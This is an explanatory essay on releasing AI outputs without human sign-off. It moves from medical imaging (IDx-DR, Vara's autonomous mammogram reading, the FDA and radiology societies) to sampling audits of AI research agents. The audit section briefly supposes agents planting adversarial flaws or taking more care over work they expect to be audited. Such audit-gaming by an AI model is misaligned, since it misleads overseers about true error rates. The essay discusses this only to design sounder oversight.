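In autonomous reading, software issues an imaging result that no physician reviews first. According to Mousa, American rules require makers of assistive software, which leaves the reading and the signature to a licensed physician, to show that it performs as well as tools already on sale. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or falls outside what it can reliably read. The requirements for autonomous software are stricter because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

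Triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans, is assistive. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, it does not point to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. If the software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads it, though perhaps later than they should.

The FDA does not count on radiologists to notice faulty software, however. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from the imaging software maker Harrison.ai to conditionally exempt four types of assistive software from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that Harrison.ai argued radiologists readily detect harmful changes in the software because they view the images themselves. The FDA replied that nobody may know a patient's true condition until a wrong output has already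 led to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. Makers of these tools must therefore still submit test results for FDA review before sale, even though a physician will sign every report.

### IDx-DR and its limits

IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. According to Retinal Physician, it was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

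The FDA's decision, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets narrow limits on the software's use. The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operator takes two photographs of each eye with one named camera model, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that they do not and should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and the clinic must test the patient again or refer them. A missing result can be a warning sign, since a cataract or severe retinopathy can make an eye hard to photograph.

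The maker tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A specialist photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three readers at a separate centre graded them without seeing the software's results. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both the software and the readers, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software identified 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the thresholds set in advance, which were 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

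The FDA therefore accepted unsigned results from software that misses about one case in eight. A patient whose case is missed should have another test a year later. The software also brings screening to clinics that have no eye specialist, and some of their patients would probably otherwise get no eye exam. The maker can't freely change the software, because a protocol sets out which changes are large enough to need a new submission to the FDA before release.

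Mousa reports that the vendor, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and indemnifies clinics for damages traceable to the software's mistakes, provided they have followed the FDA label exactly. Some malpractice policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, so a clinic might otherwise have to pay the damages itself. The indemnity also gives clinics a financial reason to respect the limits on patients and image quality.

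### Vara's certification for normal mammograms

The Berlin company Vara makes software that German screening centres already use alongside radiologists. Vara says on its website that its new certification is the first in the world for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to its press release, reposted in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), the certification is Class IIb under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

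Only exams that the software classifies as clearly normal can go unread, and at least one radiologist still reads every other exam. The certification covers organised population screening, and any rollout depends on national guidelines. Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt this use immediately. The certification permits unsigned reports but doesn't show that any programme has started issuing them.

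Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. For each site, it tracks changes in the mammography equipment, daily performance, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, radiologists there go back to reading every exam. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems. People oversee how the software performs at a site and no longer check each normal exam.

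Vara's announcement does not state what share of exams the software would clear or how many cancers it would miss among them. Monitoring can reveal a sudden scanner fault within days, but detection and recall rates give only indirect evidence of missed cancers, which may surface much later as interval cancers.

### The radiology societies' objections

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed autonomous reading in a letter to the FDA (RAPS, 2020). *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* (Ridley) gives their reasons. Scanners and imaging methods vary widely between hospitals, and the societies saw no mechanism to ensure that an algorithm kept performing well over time. They also wanted software to match a physician's ability to use context and notice secondary findings, such as a lung tumour on a scan taken for a broken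 rib. They asked the FDA to wait until supervised software was more widely used and its makers had documented its safety.

The societies did support one autonomous use. Software could look for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons and report them to the patient's care team. If the software misses a condition, the patient is generally no worse off than without the software, because a radiologist still reads the scan for its original purpose.

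ATMON directly addresses the complaint about performance over time, although the evidence that it works comes from its maker. The concern about secondary findings is harder to address with monitoring, but it probably matters less for a mammogram than for a chest scan, which shows many organs. The societies' members have an interest in keeping the work, but that does not make their technical objections wrong.

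Professional opinion has moved somewhat since then. A 2024 joint statement by several radiology societies suggests ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, according to RSNA. But the new guidance on imaging AI that the American College of Radiology (ACR) council approved in 2026 (American College of Radiology, 2026) still assumes a qualified reader. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the software. The operators in the IDx-DR trial would not have met that definition. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) also asks its members to supervise AI tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

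### Separate roles for people and software

Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, argue that software and radiologists should often do separate work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their case. Several recent studies have not found the expected benefit from combining physicians with AI. Some radiologists ignore good suggestions and others rely on bad ones because, Rajpurkar says, they "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

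Topol and Rajpurkar suggest three arrangements, which a hospital could use at different times:

- Software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and software drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that software handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

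Dividing the cases removes the signature from some reports, as Vara's product would. It could also help radiologists pay attention, because they would see cancer more often. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 women, 50 had cancer. The software cleared 8,960 exams and flagged 1,040, including 45 with cancer. A radiologist who read only the flagged exams would see cancer in 4.3% of them, compared with 0.5% of all exams.

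If the radiologist read every exam and caught 70% of cancers, as in the clinical part of the mammogram experiment, they would find 35 of the 50. To find 35 by reading only the flagged exams, they would have to catch 78% of the 45 cancers there. The prevalence effect makes this plausible, since radiologists in that experiment caught 88% when half of the cases had cancer. But only 4.3% of the flagged exams have cancer, far less than half, and nobody would look for the five cancers among the cleared exams.

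Topol and Rajpurkar do not favour complete automation on current evidence. They want hospitals to run pilot programmes, measure patient outcomes and publish the results. They also propose independent bodies to certify that software works well in practice, a task they think goes beyond the FDA's role.

### Five conditions for unsigned release

IDx-DR and Vara's software read different images in different settings, but the terms of their release are similar. They suggest five conditions:

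- The task is narrow. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and Vara's software releases only one kind of report, that an exam is normal.
- The population is known. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, and Vara's software is for women in organised screening.
- Outcome data exist. IDx-DR had a trial with independent graders, and Vara has tracked every clinical case since 2019.
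- The system refuses work outside its scope, and a person takes over.
- Someone pays for errors. Digital Diagnostics does so for IDx-DR, but Vara's announcement does not state who would pay for a missed cancer.

Both arrangements also send positive and doubtful results to a specialist, so no specialist checks the negative ones, where errors take longest to discover. A programme should therefore measure how often the software gives false negatives while specialists still read every exam.

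### A proof, a benchmark score and a safety judgement

Research outputs meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Machine-checked proof | Rerunnable benchmark result | Judgement that a model is safe to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes, for the score | No |
| Known population | Statements in one formal language | A fixed set of test questions | Future users and attackers are unknown |
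| Outcome data | The check itself | A rerun | Late, and scarce for rare disasters |
| Refusal outside scope | The checker rejects invalid steps | Software can reject incomplete files | No test recognises every new danger |
| Someone who pays | Usually little to pay for | The group that relies on it | Nobody could cover the worst cases |

A group can release a formally proved theorem without a signature if an established checker such as Lean accepts the proof and it rests on no unproved assumptions. Human approval can be the weaker check. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall that the referees of a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, could not certify it after years of work. A computer later certified it. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper, so the group could publish the theorem at once and hold back the paper's abstract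 until that is done.

A benchmark result is suitable for unsigned release if it claims only that certain code and data produce a certain score. The score doesn't show whether the code does what the report describes. Shen and colleagues' tool, ReAgent, passed 52 of the 68 repositories whose code matched the report and 5 of the 28 whose code did not. If a group had released everything ReAgent passed, the reports in 5 of the 57 releases, or about 9%, would have misdescribed the code. That error rate might be acceptable for a list of ideas to try next, but not for a method that a developer will use to train its next model.

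A judgement that a model is safe to deploy fails nearly every condition for unsigned release. It covers whatever people may do with the model, including uses nobody has thought of. Some of its parts are narrow enough to release unsigned, such as the model's score on a fixed set of dangerous requests. Concluding from those scores that the model is safe requires forecasting how people will use it and deciding how much risk to accept. Withdrawing the model may not undo the harm, whereas a screening site that returns to full reading at least protects its next patients. A signature establishes who decided to accept the risk, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

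### Sampling audits

Instead of having someone sign everything, a group can use a sampling audit, in which experts check a random share of accepted work to estimate the error rate of the whole. Suppose that a share p of the accepted reports is flawed and that auditors choose n reports at random. If they recognise every flaw, the chance that they find none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. If the true error rate were higher than that, the auditors would have found at least one flaw more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the bound is approximately:

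p ≈ 3 / n

With no errors in 300 checks, the error rate is probably no higher than 1%. But if the auditors catch only a share s of the flaws, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

| Checks with no errors found | Bound if auditors catch every error | Bound if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 20% |
| 300 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

Agents need an error rate well below the limit to pass such an audit reliably. If 0.5% of reports are flawed and the auditors catch every flaw, 300 checks will come back clean only 22% of the time. A single error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the group then drew new samples until one came back clean, the bound would no longer be valid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to sequential designs, in which auditors decide after each check whether to continue, under rules that preserve the statistical guarantee.

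The great advantage of an audit is that the sample doesn't have to grow with the output. To bound the error rate at 1%, a group needs about 300 checks that find no errors, whether its agents have written 3,000 reports or 300,000. At three working days per report, those checks take 900 working days, while reading all 3,000 reports would take 9,000. Checking individual claims would be quicker, but a low error rate per claim can still leave many reports with at least one error.

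An audit also leaves most errors in place. If 30 of the 3,000 reports are flawed, a perfect audit of 300 will find about three, and the other 27 will stay in use. This is tolerable if errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, but much less so if they are rare and serious. In the screening example, about one cleared exam in 1,800 contained a cancer. Auditors would have to check about 5,400 cleared exams and find no cancers just to show that the rate was no higher than that.

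Safety tests on a deployed model have the same limitation. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. For a model used a million times a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and nobody can sample uses that have not happened yet.

### Updates, linked results and hidden errors

An audit measures the error rate of the agents that produced the sample. If the developer replaces the model behind them, that rate may no longer apply, even if the new model is better on average. The FDA made a similar argument when it rejected the Harrison.ai petition, saying that approval of one device does not establish that the maker's methods will suit the next. Repeating the audit for each model could be expensive. If a developer changed models every three months and each check took an auditor three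 days, 300 checks per model would require about 14 full-time auditors.

The 3/n rule also assumes that each check gives independent information. Agents often share code, data and earlier results, so one mistake can affect a whole project. Suppose the 300 audited reports come from 30 projects with ten reports each, and the correlation between errors within a project is 0.5. The formula that gave the number of independent votes among model judges can be used here too:

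effective checks = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The bound then rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling from more projects. They should also check widely used results separately, because a random audit is no more likely to pick a report that 50 others rely on than one that nobody uses.

Adversarial errors affect s, the share of flaws that auditors catch. If auditors catch the remaining flaws only 5% of the time, 300 clean checks give a bound of 20%. Planted flaws can help estimate s only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Auditors should choose the sample after the agents submit their work, so that the agents cannot take more care over the reports in it. As with any independent check, the developer should keep the results out of training.

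### Three levels of checking

Gusev and Bernal Neira combine audits with three levels of checking. The most basic is mechanical, such as a proof checker, an automated test or a rerun. At the second level, other agents judge whether an argument holds, whether a formal statement matches the paper and whether the result is new. At the third, people make the same kinds of judgement.

Each field would decide which level of review each kind of result needs. Experts would audit a random sample of the claims agents accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. A kind of result could move from human to agent review once audits showed that agents judged it at least as well as people, and would move back if a later audit showed otherwise. Some questions, such as whether a result is important, have no known right answer. For these, the field would compare judgements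 with later events, for example whether anyone used the result.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that agents present their work as separate claims, each with a record of what someone has checked and what remains unchecked. This would give readers something like the label on IDx-DR. A field could still require human review of results that might do harm or that people need to understand to keep control of the field's direction, but it should describe this requirement as a policy and give the reason. On some software teams, people already review only the changes they consider risky, and tests and agents cover the rest.

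The proposal uses scarce human attention sensibly, but each level has weaknesses. Mechanical checks depend on the checking program, and a faulty checker in Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project accepted steps it should have rejected. Agents may share blind spots with the agents they review, so Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend a mix of different models, formal checks, reruns and people.

The human auditors are a weak point too. If they caught only a quarter to a third of errors, like the peer reviewers in the controlled trials, a published error rate of 1% would imply a true rate of 3% to 4%. The test for moving a result to agent review has a similar flaw, because it would not count errors that agents, ordinary reviewers and auditors all miss.

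Gusev and Bernal Neira do not specify who would pay if a result accepted on agent review turned out to be wrong. A research organisation could adapt the indemnity for IDx-DR. For results within a stated scope, it could promise to correct errors, warn everyone who had used a faulty result and pay to redo work that relied on it.
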